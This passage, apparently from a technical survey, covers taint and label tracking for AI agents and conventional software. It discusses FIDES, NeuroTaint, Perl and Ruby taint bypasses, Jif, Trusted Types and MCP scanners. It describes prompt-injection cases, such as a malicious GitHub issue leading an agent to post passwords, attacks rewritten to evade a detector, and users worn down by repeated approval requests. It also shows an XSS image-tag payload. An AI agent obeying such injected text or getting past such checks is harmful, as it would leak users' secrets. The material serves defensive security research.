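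Removing half of the unneeded labels can unblock less than half of the harmless work, because a single untrusted label is enough to block a call. The calls in this test had about four inputs each. If a harmless call has three unneeded untrusted labels and Sightline has an independent 50% chance of removing each, it removes all three only one time in eight. Xu and colleagues counted labels rather than completed tasks, so they did not measure the benefit to users.

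A policy that blocked untrusted calls with side effects stopped all 34 attack calls in the test. It did so even when only the attacker's text counted as untrusted, so no other label could trigger the block by chance. With so few attacks, the true share getting through could be as high as about 8%. GIF let through at most one attack call on average, but it removed far less label creep.

Sightline's chosen error rate also depends on new calls resembling the examples used to set the threshold, and attackers have a strong incentive to make them differ. AutoDojo's attacks became much more effective once a model rewrote them to get past PIGuard, but the attacks in the Sightline test had not been rewritten to look unused. FIDES avoids this weakness because its rule for combining labels ignores the wording of the text.

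### NeuroTaint and FIDES by type of flow

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which checks an agent's records after a run, so it can find a dangerous flow but not block it. It looks for copied or reworded text from a source in the arguments of a later tool call. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call with the source replaced by neutral text. It also keeps labels from one session to the next.

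The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a real flow from source to sink. Their test set, TaintBench, is unrelated to the Android malware benchmark of the same name. They compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES that treats a path from a source tool to a sink tool as evidence of a flow.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
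|---|---|---|---|
| **Real flow** | | | |
| Text copied or nearly copied | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Text spread over several fragments | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Flow between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source affects only the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other real flows | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| **No real flow** | | | |
| Source and sink used, but unconnected | 140 | 1 | 94 |
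| Source and output on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Output based on the model's general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Other clean scenarios | 40 | 0 | 0 |

NeuroTaint had 92.1% precision and 93.5% recall, compared with 50.5% and 54.0% for FIDES. The 94 false alarms in unconnected scenarios are to be expected from the cautious rule, under which an agent that reads a web page and later writes a report looks suspicious even if it used nothing from the page.

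The low recall is more surprising, because a rule that keeps every label should rarely miss a flow within one session. Recall was low partly because this version of FIDES flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. That looks more like a problem with how the researchers connected FIDES to those frameworks than with its rule for combining labels. The misses between sessions are more informative, because FIDES had no label left to follow once the first session ended.

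NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the text was only on the same topic, because it treats similar meaning as one of its main signs of a flow. The test set contains few such scenarios, but agents routinely read about a subject and then write about it. If half of the 200 harmless scenarios had been like this, and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have been about 65%.

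Cai and colleagues also had a second language model review the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged and decide whether the agent's action was unsafe. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, false alarms fell from 16 to zero, but unblocked real flows rose from 13 to 21. With the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini, false alarms also fell to zero, but unblocked real flows rose to 74.

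## What developers and users do when a label blocks their work

When a tracker stops a program, the programmer can fix the program, correct a wrong label, or bypass the check. Bypassing the check is often quickest, and in Perl it takes one line of code.

### Clearing the mark in Perl

Perl's taint mode lets the programmer decide when data is safe. The programmer matches the data against a pattern, and any text the pattern captures comes out without a mark. Here is a Perl version of the program that looks up a running process by its number. (It leaves out the lines that set the search path for commands, which taint mode also requires.)

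```
$pid = shift;                          # marked: it comes from outside
if ($pid =~ /^(\d+)$/) { $pid = $1 }   # clears the mark if all digits
system("ps auxw | grep $pid");
```

`\d+` stands for one or more digits, and `$1` is the text that the parentheses captured. If a visitor enters 4312, the pattern matches and Perl runs the command. If an attacker adds a semicolon and a second command, the pattern doesn't match, `$pid` keeps its mark and Perl stops the program. Now suppose a programmer who is tired of the error message changes the middle line:

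```
if ($pid =~ /(.+)/) { $pid = $1 }
```

The pattern `.+` matches any text, so Perl clears the mark and runs both of the attacker's commands. Perl's security manual warns that such a pattern "lets everything through, but Perl doesn't check for that". Perl's design assumes that anyone who uses captured text knew what they were doing when they wrote the pattern.

Programmers can also clear a mark by accident, because they use patterns for more than checking data. A program might use `/^(\w+)=(.*)$/` to split a line of settings into a name and a value. Both parts come out unmarked, although nobody has checked the value. Modern Perl Books' *The Hasty Generalization of Language Features* (2012) uses taint mode as an example of a hastily generalized feature.

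It is hard to count how often programmers do either of these things, since a pattern that removes the protection looks much like one that performs a useful check. At least one textbook taught the technique mainly as a way to keep a script running. Callender (2001), in *Perl for Web Site Management*, has a website guestbook that clears its visitors' entries like this:

```
if ($sub{$_} =~ /^([^<]*)$/) { $sub{$_} = $1; }
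```

The pattern accepts any text without a `<`. The script has already removed every `<`, so the pattern always matches. Callender explains that the line is there so that Perl won't stop the script when it saves the entry.

This override is defensible for a guestbook, where removing `<` keeps visitors from adding their own HTML tags to the page. But Perl has only one taint mark, so removing it clears the entry for every other use too. If someone later adds a line that passes the entry to a system command, taint mode will let a semicolon through.

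*The value of taint checks in CGI scripts*, by system administrators at the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, describes a web script with a faulty pattern. Without taint checks, the fault let an outsider run commands on the server, but with them the pattern failed to match and the script did nothing useful. The administrators preferred the script that did nothing, although they accepted that its developer would rather have the version that worked. They almost always refuse to run Perl or Ruby web scripts without taint checks, so a developer who finds the checks annoying can't simply switch them off.

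### Why Ruby dropped its taint mechanism

Ruby, another scripting language, copied taint tracking from Perl but made the mark even easier to remove. Programmers could clear it by calling a method named `untaint`, without matching the data against a pattern. At level 0 of a setting called `$SAFE`, Ruby allowed any use of marked data, and at level 1 it blocked marked data from being run as code.

In 2013, Maeda asked other Ruby developers in *Remove $SAFE* whether anyone still used the setting. Attackers had recently exploited a flaw in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for websites. Nathan Zook argued that $SAFE level 1 would have prevented the attacks, and described how programmers treat such settings: "See the security mechanism. Disable the security mechanism. Repeat." This was his opinion; he wanted to keep the checks and gave no figures.

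Charles Nutter, a developer of JRuby, a version of Ruby that runs on Java, wasn't sure that level 1 would have helped. JRuby had gone without `$SAFE` for a long time, and the only complaints came from people who wrongly thought they needed it or had just noticed it was missing. He had also found that removing taint checks made some small operations 10–15% faster.

The mechanism lasted until 2019, when Naruse's *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust* proposed removing it because nobody used it any more, it had caused several vulnerabilities, and it took too much work to maintain. Naruse also showed that Rack, the software through which Ruby web applications commonly receive requests, passed on visitors' input without marking it as untrusted, so a developer who switched on the checks would have had no protection against the most obvious source of untrusted data.

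Other developers had kept calling `untaint` anyway. Jeremy Evans, who removed taint tracking from Ruby, wrote that code often called the taint methods "without caring what they actually do", other than to make certain built-in functions accept the data. He thought it unlikely that any program relied on data being tainted, though some might rely on it being untainted. One programmer said he used the taint mark to record which objects his program had modified.

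Evans had to change about 25 code repositories. Ruby's taint methods did nothing from version 2.7 onward, and the language's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, scheduled their deletion for version 3.2.

Annoyance with blocked work was only part of the reason. When the main source is not marked, the check never catches anything, but it still slows everyone's programs and has to be maintained. An agent's developers could face the same problem if most of their MCP servers supply no labels.

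Perl's maintainers considered a similar step two years later. *Making Taint support optional in Perl* (2021) estimates that taint support slows programs by about 10% in some cases, even when they don't use it, and suggests that very few people use it. The plan was to let people build Perl without taint support, make that the default after at least two years, and perhaps remove the feature later.

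Some replies contradicted the premise. The leader of one team wrote that dozens of its web applications relied on taint mode. Another user said his company's code was not in Perl's public library, so nobody outside the company would know that it used the feature. Similarly, in 2013, after Maeda had named a blogging program as the only application that used Ruby's strictest safety level, a developer replied that his company's product had used it since about 2006. People who count uses of a security feature in public code can miss the organisations that rely on it most.

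### Declassification in Jif

Jif, a Java dialect with flow labels, requires programmers to write each exception to the label rules into the code. `declassify(x, {})` returns the value of `x` with a public label, and the compiler accepts it only if the code has the authority of the person who owns `x`. In *Security-Typed Languages for Implementation of Cryptographic Protocols* (2005), Askarov and Sabelfeld describe a Jif program that lets two people play poker online without a trusted dealer. They believed it was the largest program anyone had written in such a language. Its main class lowers labels in 14 places.

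| What the program releases | Places | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A public key and another public setting | 2 | The program creates them together with secret data |
| Signatures, set-up data and encrypted cards | 8 | The program computes them from secrets, but cryptography protects the secrets |
| Whether a step in drawing a card failed | 1 | The other code has to know, but doesn't need the details |
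| A player's secret key and secret shuffle | 3 | The players exchange them after the game to check for cheating |

The game couldn't work without most of these, since an encrypted card is useless if the program isn't allowed to send it. None of them is there to silence a false alarm. A reviewer checking for deliberate leaks can search for `declassify` and read a short list of statements, whereas in Perl they would have to read every regular expression.

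The release in the last row of the table is still dangerous, because releasing a key too early reveals the player's hand. Jif gave programmers no way to specify when a release was allowed, so the researchers added a flag in ordinary code that makes the program fail if it uses the key after releasing it. Another leak involved no declassification. Jif's description of a standard Java function for copying arrays omitted the fact that the function changes the array it copies into, so the compiler let programs use it to copy a secret array into a public one.

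Other researchers built two web applications in a later version of Jif, one for messages that need a reviewer's approval and one for shared calendars. Including code for managing users, the applications had about 4,000 lines and 180 statements that lowered a label. The researchers counted 39 separate decisions behind those statements, since a single decision often takes several statements, one for each part of a data structure.

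- Twenty-six came from the way the programmers had designed access to data. For example, they had labelled all calendar events as belonging to the application, so the code had to lower the label each time it showed someone an event.
- Twelve were part of the application's purpose, such as letting a newly invited person see the details of a meeting.
- One was needed only because the compiler could not tell that a flow was harmless.

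Jif may have raised more than one false alarm, because a count of declassifications leaves out alarms that programmers handled in other ways. They can often avoid an alarm by rewriting the code, for instance by first checking that an object exists. They can also write an empty error handler, as the developers of the Civitas voting system often did.

The poker and calendar programs are also favourable cases. Experts in information flow wrote them to find out how well the language worked, so they had good reason to think about each exception and record why they made it.

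### Thirteen web developers and Trusted Types

Trusted Types is a browser mechanism that protects against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own code to run in the browsers of a website's visitors. When a site switches it on, the browser refuses to pass plain text to operations that could run it as code. The text must first go through a sanitizer written by the site's developer. A developer needs up to three sanitizers, one each for HTML, JavaScript code and script addresses.

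In *Trust Me If You Can*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues (2024) watched 13 people with web development experience add Trusted Types to a small web application. The application included Twitter and Facebook widgets, Google Analytics, and an advertising service the researchers had written. Participants could use any library or website they liked. The sessions, held in 2022 and 2023, lasted 83 minutes on average, including an interview.

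The researchers had to make the task easier as they went along. Two people who tried it beforehand got nowhere near a solution, so the researchers removed a map and a comment system from the application. Later they also supplied starter code whose sanitizers returned their input unchanged:

```
createHTML: input => input
```

This is the browser equivalent of Perl's `(.+)`. The browser accepts it, but the site gains no protection. One participant ran the site with it, but the researchers provided the code, so this isn't evidence of what developers do on their own.

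Seven of the 13 participants ended up with a secure HTML sanitizer. The secure solutions used an existing library, and every sanitizer that participants wrote themselves was easy to bypass. With so few participants, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 81%.

Some of the insecure fixes were a direct response to blocked work. Most participants started with an example from the documentation that replaces every `<` with a code that only displays the character. This is safe, but it destroys all HTML tags, and the Twitter and Facebook widgets stopped working. Two participants then changed the function to remove only `<script`. An attacker can get past that with an image tag:

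```
<img src=foo onerror=alert(1)>
```

No image called `foo` exists, so the browser runs the code after `onerror`. Here that code only shows a message, but an attacker could replace it with code that steals the visitor's login.

Five participants wrote a list of allowed script addresses, and some noticed that one address contained a string that seemed to change from visit to visit. They then allowed any address on the same host, or any address that began the same way. An attacker can get past such a rule if the allowed host has a page that redirects to other sites or returns code chosen by the caller.

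For JavaScript, five participants first reused their HTML sanitizer. It turned the comparison `i <= 5` into `i &lt;= 5`, which is invalid code and broke the advertisement. Participants suggested several other methods, including digital signatures and lists of permitted patterns, but none fully solved the problem. The researchers' own method was to allow code based on which function was trying to run it, but this fails if that function has a flaw. The participants weren't entirely to blame for their workarounds, because the mechanism required a check that even the researchers could not write securely.

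All 13 participants considered cross-site scripting a serious problem, but ten thought less of Trusted Types after using it. Five of those ten objected mainly to the amount of work. Three participants said they would consider Trusted Types for private projects but not at their company.

Developers might do better with a week, a colleague to review the code and a real site to protect than in a test lasting just over an hour. According to a 2021 report that Roth and colleagues cite, Google had deployed Trusted Types on 130 of its services and had seen no attacks of this kind on the protected applications.

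### Approval requests from AI agents

The user of an AI agent usually can't rewrite a policy or add a sanitizer, but may be able to approve a blocked call. With the `approval_on_violation` setting in FIDES, the framework asks the user to approve a call that breaks a policy instead of refusing it. According to Microsoft, the request shows the tool and the label that caused the block. Microsoft lists these approvals among the current limitations because they are coarse, and wants better ways to tell users why the agent is asking.

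Microsoft's own example shows how a label that is too broad could get users into the habit of approving requests. The agent that sorts GitHub issues can read files so that it can quote relevant source code in its comments. But everything it reads from a file counts as private, so every comment that quotes the code triggers an approval request. If the repository is public, the code is too, so the user should approve.

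Suppose the user has approved 20 such comments when the agent reads a malicious issue, opens the file with the passwords and tries to post them. The new request shows the same tool and label as the earlier ones, so the user can stop the attack only by reading the comment, if the request shows it. Once the agent has read any file, the run also stays labelled private, so even a comment that quotes nothing needs approval. The developer could avoid most of these requests by labelling public source files as public and only files such as `.env` as private.

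Real attacks may be so rare that users rarely see a request they should refuse. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, nine of about 109 alarms were real. If attacks were 100 times rarer and the tracker were equally accurate, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. Someone who answered 20 requests each working day would see a real attack about once every 11 weeks.

Many applications never ask the user for approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. A language model classified each application's code, and 96.5% of its answers were correct in a manual check of 30 applications.

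| Control in the application | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Waits for the user's approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |
| Has neither an approval step nor a way to disable tools | 20.0% |

The most common combination of controls, found in 40.0% of applications, was logging and a list of enabled tools, without an approval step. In these applications, the user chooses the tools in advance and the model can then call them freely. Majeed and colleagues infer that most developers who add controls prefer settings made before a session to interruptions during it. About 10% of the applications are components that manage or relay MCP servers and don't serve users directly, so some may have nobody to interrupt.

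The 37.2% figure covers applications whose code contains an approval step, but some calls may not go through it. The application 5ire, for example, lets the user answer "always", "never" or "only once". After an "always", the tool runs without further approval, even if the agent has since read a stranger's email. Yao and colleagues found that approval steps were even rarer in the default behaviour of popular hosts.

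Developers of autonomous agents object to approval steps because an agent that waits for a person isn't autonomous. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog contrasts these developers, who "treat confirmations as friction", with companies that want more annotations than MCP offers. Neither group was getting much from the existing annotations. No MCP client used them to explain an approval request, so a user deciding whether to allow a call didn't see whether the developer had marked the tool as destructive.

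The post also reports that about 17% of users enable the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which keeps an agent from changing anything. Many people use an agent precisely so that it will change files, so those who leave the mode off are not necessarily careless. Still, the figure suggests that only a minority of users will turn on a protection that removes useful functions.

### Telling correct overrides from mistakes

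People who override a block are often right. The user should approve the blocked email to Dana, for example, because the weather page had nothing to do with it. If more hosts followed MCP's cautious rule for tools without annotations, users would get many more approval requests that they should grant. Experience with Jif also shows that programs need deliberate exceptions even when the labels are accurate.

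A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose each of the 109 alarms from the earlier calculation becomes an approval request.

| User | Harmless calls approved | Attacks approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 100 of 100 | 0 of 9 | 92% |
| Approves everything | 100 of 100 | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Refuses one request in ten at random | 90 of 100 | about 8 of 9 | 90% |

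The user who refuses at random has the lowest approval rate but lets nearly all the attacks through. If real attacks were even rarer, a perfect user would approve almost every request and would be hard to distinguish, by approval rate, from someone who approves requests without reading them.

To separate the two, researchers would need to know which of the approved calls were dangerous. FIDES already records the labels and the policy decision for each call. Someone who understood the task would also have to judge a sample of the blocked calls without knowing what the user had decided. These judgments would show what share of blocks were false alarms and what share of overrides were correct.

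Such a sample would contain few attacks, so a company could also plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests and count how many its users approved. If users approved five out of 50, the true approval rate would probably be between 3% and 22%. The company could learn more by comparing users who had first answered many false alarms with users who had answered only a few. If the first group approved more of the planted requests, the false alarms would be making people less careful.

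Another way to test why users override blocks is to give them a more precise tracker that removes many of the false alarms. If they were overriding blocks mainly because the blocks were wrong, they should then approve a smaller share of requests. If they still approve nearly everything, habit is the more likely cause.

Overrides also differ in how much they permit. Approving one email to Dana doesn't affect the next call, but answering "always" approves calls nobody has seen yet, and a careless Perl pattern removes the mark for the rest of the program. A user or developer can correctly approve one case and still let a later attack through, so a record of overrides should include how long each one lasted and what else it allowed.

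## Whether security teams or software can supply better labels

The 13 web developers who tried Trusted Types had to supply their own sanitizers, and nearly half ended up without a secure one for HTML. Trusted Types grew out of a system at Google in which a security team writes the sanitizers and other developers only have to use them.

### Google's safe types

Wang, Bangert and Kern (2021), in *If It’s Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe how Google applied this system to the work of tens of thousands of engineers. Google's compiler rejects JavaScript code that sends plain text to an operation that could run it. The security team listed these operations by reading the web standards, then added risky functions from libraries that are popular at Google. For each banned operation, developers get a safe version that accepts only a special type of value. Here is a banned line that writes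 HTML to a page, followed by its replacement:

```
document.write(html);
safeDocumentWrite(document, SafeHtml.sanitize(html));
```

The type `SafeHtml` works like an integrity label. Developers can create a `SafeHtml` value in four ways:

- from fixed text in the program, which an attacker can't change
- with the security team's sanitizer
- from a template that makes any inserted text safe
- by converting the text unchanged, which requires a security expert's approval.

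The compiler checks the type at the sink and doesn't trace where the text came from, so it can't lose a taint mark along the way as FlowDroid did. It treats plain text as unsafe, so a developer who forgets the label gets an error message, often with a suggested fix. FIDES, by contrast, treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted by default.

Google exempted existing code at first because rewriting it all at once would have stopped other work. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files were still exempt from any check. Developers could also request exemptions for new code. From October 2018 to February 2019, the security team received fewer than eight requests a week on average, while developers submitted about 10,000 JavaScript changes a week. Reviewers approved some requests, asked for changes to others, and rejected those where a safe type would have worked.

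In one heavily developed product, reported cross-site scripting flaws of the relevant kind fell from ten in the year before adoption to two during adoption and one in the year after. If adoption had made no difference, and each of the 11 flaws from the years before and after had been equally likely to fall in either year, the chance of one or none in the later year would have been 12/2,048, or about 0.6%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the team was one of the first to adopt the system and spent about a year rewriting its code, and the rewriting may have removed some flaws by itself.

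Across Google, these flaws also became a smaller share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported. A growing share of the flaws were in old, exempt code, even though the amount of such code was shrinking. If another security measure had caused the whole decline, there would be no obvious reason for new code to improve more than old code.

A developer can still get around the compiler's checks with an unusual type conversion. Wang and colleagues say this is rarely a problem at Google because such code stands out in review. Like Perl's taint mode, the system mainly protects honest programmers from their own mistakes.

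### Rules written by Facebook's security engineers

Facebook used taint tracking and had security engineers maintain the lists of sources and sinks. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes Zoncolan, a static taint tracker that can analyse the more than 100 million lines of code behind the company's website in under 30 minutes.

A new rule usually starts with a real vulnerability. A security engineer and Zoncolan's developers write a rule that would have caught it, run the rule on the existing code, and adjust it until it produces few enough false alarms. Until then, only security engineers see its alarms. When they find a false alarm, they explain the mistake to the developers, who refine the tool. Once a rule is accurate enough, Zoncolan applies it to every proposed code change. About a third of the rule categories had reached this stage.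 For the most accurate ones, Zoncolan comments on the programmer's code without involving a security engineer.

| Measure | Zoncolan |
|---|---|
| Share of severe security bugs detected with it | 43.3% |
| Share of reports that led to action | About 80% |
| Severe bugs caught in proposed changes, six months | 211 |
| Severe bugs caught in existing code, six months | 122 |
| Known misses in categories it covers | About 11 |

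The 43.3% isn't recall, because nobody knows how many severe bugs escaped all of Facebook's methods. The 11 misses include only bugs found in other ways, such as by outside researchers. Some of them resulted from incomplete descriptions of the code, much like the missing list entries on Android. The 80% isn't precision either, because engineers may leave a real but minor flaw unfixed.

Facebook did publish a count of false alarms for Pysa, a similar tracker for Python. According to Facebook's *Pysa*, the tracker reported 330 issues in proposed code changes in the first half of 2020. Of these, 49 were significant, 131 were real but less serious, and 150 were false alarms.

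precision: (49 + 131) / 330 ≈ 55%

Pysa also found 44% of the issues that engineers detected in Instagram's server code. Security engineers were the tool's main users, and Facebook accepted many false alarms to avoid missing real flaws. The engineers further adjusted some rules until every report those rules produced was valid.

Pysa's users can deal with a false alarm in two ways. They can declare a function to be a sanitizer, which makes Pysa stop following any data that passes through it, or they can have Pysa attach a note to the data and ignore that data only at certain sinks. In the Perl guestbook, clearing an entry for display on a web page also cleared it for use in a system command. A note that applied only to web pages would have avoided this.

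The timing of an alarm can matter as much as its accuracy. Facebook's developers at first received overnight reports from Infer, another analyser, and fixed almost none of the issues. They fixed more than 70% when the same analysis appeared as comments on code they were still working on, even though the share of false alarms hadn't changed.

These rules need continual work. Facebook's *mariana trench* (2021), about its tracker for Android apps, explains that after listing sources and sinks, engineers must review the results and refine the rules. Facebook could have the same people study the misses, change the tracker and block unsafe code. Someone who installs a stranger's MCP server usually can't stop unsafe code from entering the server's codebase.

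### Learning labels from many programs

Few organisations can afford a team like this, so researchers have tried to infer the lists from existing code. SuSi learned from the features of individual Android methods. *Specification Inference for Explicit Information Flow Problems* (Livshits, Nori and colleagues, 2009) presents Merlin, which instead infers the lists from how data moves between functions.

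Merlin first draws a graph with an arrow between two functions wherever information flows from one to the other. For example, two functions that read data might both send it to `Cleanse`, which sends its result to `WriteData`. If programmers usually make outside data safe before using it, this pattern suggests that the readers are sources, `Cleanse` is a sanitizer and `WriteData` is a sink. Merlin combines many such clues to estimate the probability of each role. Using the inferred roles, the researchers found more than 300 new vulnerabilities in ten web applications already in use.

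Seldon (2019) applies the idea to a much larger collection of programs. *InspectJS* (2021), which builds on it, explains that Seldon turns these expectations into a linear optimisation problem. Consider this program:

```
name = get_field()
safe = clean(name)
run_query(safe)
```

Seldon gives each function a score between 0 and 1 for each role. In simplified form, one of its rules for this program is

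sanitizer(clean) + sink(run_query) ≤ source(get_field) + C

where C is a constant. Suppose C is 1, and a person has already labelled `clean` as a sanitizer and `run_query` as a sink. The left side is then 2, so `get_field` has to score 1 as a source. The rule reflects the expectation that a programmer who sanitizes data on its way to a sink probably got it from an untrusted place. If several functions come before `clean`, their source scores are added together, and Seldon needs other programs to work out which of them is the source. No set of scores satisfies every rule, so Seldon looks for the one that breaks them least.

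Seldon inferred almost 7,000 roles from fewer than 300 handwritten labels. An estimated 67% of the inferred roles were correct, which leaves about 2,300 wrong. As with CoDoC's lists, the number of false alarms these errors cause depends on how often programs use the mislabeled functions.

This method would have less evidence to learn from in agents. An agent chooses its tool calls as it runs, so there is often no program connecting the tool that reads an issue to the tool that posts a comment. Records of past runs could replace the missing code, but they would seldom contain a sanitizer, which Merlin and Seldon depend on. Labels learned for one tool may also not apply to another. Afsar compared the names and descriptions of 2,756 MCP tools and found no near-duplicates between servers, although the comparison would miss tools that do the same job but are described differently.

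### IRIS and labels from a language model

A language model can label a function it has never seen in use, because the name and documentation often show what the function does. IRIS uses this ability to write lists for CodeQL. *vEcho* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. A language model goes through the functions a project uses and decides which are sources and which are sinks.
2. CodeQL searches for flows between them.
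3. The language model reviews the reported flows and discards those it considers false alarms.

The original test covered 120 Java projects with known vulnerabilities. According to *Less Is More* (2026), IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of the vulnerabilities, CodeQL with its standard lists found 27, and IRIS raised fewer false alarms.

CodeQL: 27/120 ≈ 23%

IRIS: 55/120 ≈ 46%

The gain of 28 equals 30% of the 93 vulnerabilities that CodeQL had missed. In the Android malware study, FlowDroid used better lists to find between about a fifth and a half of the flows it had missed. In both cases, many flows still went undetected with the new lists.

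*QLCoder* tried IRIS on 65 vulnerabilities from 2025 and could use it for only 24. Some searches ran out of memory because IRIS's lists had so many entries. The paper's own tool, also called QLCoder, has a language model write a complete CodeQL search for a particular known vulnerability, and it succeeded in 53.4% of cases. That rate isn't comparable with IRIS's 46%, because QLCoder starts with information about the flaw it has to find.

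*Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) tested lists and searches separately on 132 Java vulnerabilities. Searches written by the paper's system, MoCQ, outperformed CodeQL's searches, whether both used CodeQL's lists or IRIS's. IRIS's lists and MoCQ's searches had complementary benefits, which is further evidence that lists and tracking are separate sources of error.

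Language models also make mistakes when they write lists of sources and sinks. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examined 39 Java vulnerabilities missed by LLMDFA, another tool that has a model write the list. In 38 of them, the functions on the model's list didn't match those the project used. LLMDFA gives the model a few examples, and the model's answers tended to resemble them. An agent developer who showed a model example labels for an email tool and a web browser might likewise get poor labels for a payroll tool.

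Software can check some of a model's answers. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026), a language model writes summaries of how marks pass through functions in the programming language Go, and an algorithm checks that the summaries don't leave out real flows. A check like this could have caught CodeQL's gap with web addresses. It can work because a function's code determines which inputs may affect the result. An algorithm can't determine from code whether a document is confidential or whether a company trusts a supplier, so those labels need a different kind of check. APPA's ceilings limit the damage from a wrong label but don't detect it.

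Some questions about flows are also hard to answer from the code. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 could determine if an attacker's text could pass through a call to a language model and reach a dangerous operation. GPT-5.5 was given the code, the prompt and the output of the call, but its F-measure was only 50%.

### TaintTyper's recall of 1

TaintTyper automates a different part of the work. The developers of *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)* give it the sources and sinks, and it labels the Java code in between. Consider a function that returns the folder part of a file path:

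```
String parentPath(String path) {
  return path.substring(0, path.lastIndexOf("/"));
}
```

TaintTyper can label this function `@PolyTaint`, meaning that the result is tainted only if the input is. It makes the same assumption about library functions without labels. That assumption would have tracked the password that FlowDroid lost in `appendQueryParameter`, but it fails when a library function changes another object instead of returning a value.

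The researchers compared TaintTyper with CodeQL and an academic tracker, P/Taint, on seven Java projects. They had no full list of real flows, so they combined the correct reports from all three tools and treated those 93 as the complete set. The totals below are calculated from their rounded figures for each project.

| Tracker | Flows found, of 93 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 45 | 48% | 73% |
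| TaintTyper | 93 | 100% | 69% |

TaintTyper's recall of 1 means it found every real flow that the other two trackers did. As in Pauck and colleagues' Android comparison, a flow that every tracker missed doesn't count against recall.

TaintTyper found all 45 of CodeQL's flows, which is still informative because it could have missed some. The 45 aren't a random sample of all real flows, since flows that CodeQL can find are likely to be easier for other trackers too. If they were random, TaintTyper's true recall would probably be above 93%. On older test programs with known flaws, TaintTyper missed one of 137 flows in one set and 15 of 745 in another. The 745 also came from a tracker's reports, and 693 were in a single program.

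Across the seven projects, TaintTyper added 1,534 labels and two of the researchers added 1,530 by hand, but their choices sometimes differed. TaintTyper looks for labels that reduce the number of errors, so it left out some that the researchers had added to record a rule the code was meant to follow. An automatic labeller for agents could have a similar bias if its developers rewarded it for reducing the number of blocked calls.

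### Labelling agent tools automatically

In 2026, researchers used software to label agent tools on a large scale but seldom measured the software's accuracy. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites work by Li and Gao that sorted the tools in 67,057 MCP registry entries into safety categories by matching patterns in the tools' definitions. Labels made this way repeat any mistakes in what developers write, and DCIChecker's results suggest that about 13% of tool descriptions are wrong or misleading.

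Reading the code avoids this problem. In Yao and colleagues' audit of destructive tools, two people rechecked the language models' labels and disputed only those that were too cautious. That is encouraging, but even with no dangerous errors in 56 labels, the true rate could still be about 5%. The test also covered only one property, on tools that a script had already picked out as possibly destructive.

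A security team could use this difference between errors to save time. If software labels a company's 200 tools and marks 120 as harmless, a person could check those 120 first, because only a wrong "harmless" label can let an attack through.

SCAN-MCP also reads tool code, but it looks for vulnerabilities. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) reports that SCAN-MCP scanned 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers, examining each tool's code and the connections between tools. The researchers counted a finding as unconfirmed if they couldn't meet the requirements for running the tool, so the share they confirmed may understate SCAN-MCP's precision. Checking reported flaws also doesn't measure how many flaws SCAN-MCP missed.

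### How reliable MCP scanners are

Many alerts from MCP security scanners are wrong. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 MCP servers and got more than 37,000 of them running for testing. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were real. The scanners also often disagreed with each other.

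A warning that applies to nearly every server does little to help a user choose between them. If half of all servers were risky and the scanners caught every one, they would also have to flag about 94% of the safe servers to flag 96.89% of all servers.

Adding a second model can remove many alerts, but it doesn't show which model is right. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent based on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers. A second agent using the same model removed obvious errors and kept just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 to Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438 (19%) for people to review.

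Scanners can also miss deliberate attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested the scanner mcp-scan on 120 malicious servers generated for the study, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner detected four, all with malicious instructions in their tool descriptions. Newer versions may do better, but passing such a scan isn't enough to justify labeling a server "trusted".

These results are only indirect evidence of how well software could label tools, because a scanner has to determine whether an attacker can exploit a tool, while a label may only need to record that the tool sends email. Even so, a company that turned scanner alerts into labels would block many harmless tools, and it would let attacks through if it treated every tool without an alert as safe.

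### Company tools and public servers

Wang and colleagues list four conditions that made their system easier to adopt. A company that builds its own agent tools can meet all of them, but public MCP servers mostly can't.

| Condition at Google | A company's own tools | Public MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reviews every code change | The company can require it | Each server's developer decides |
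| Security experts can read nearly all the code | Yes, if the company gives them access | Half the servers in the registry are available only in hosted form |
| Certain files have owners who must approve changes | The security team can own the labels | Developers can change a tool without asking its users |
| All code goes through the same compiler | All tool calls can go through the same gateway | Each host applies its own rules |

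The gateway could work like Google's compiler and reject any tool without an approved label. A developer who connected a new payroll tool would get an error immediately and have to ask the security team for a label before an agent could use the tool.

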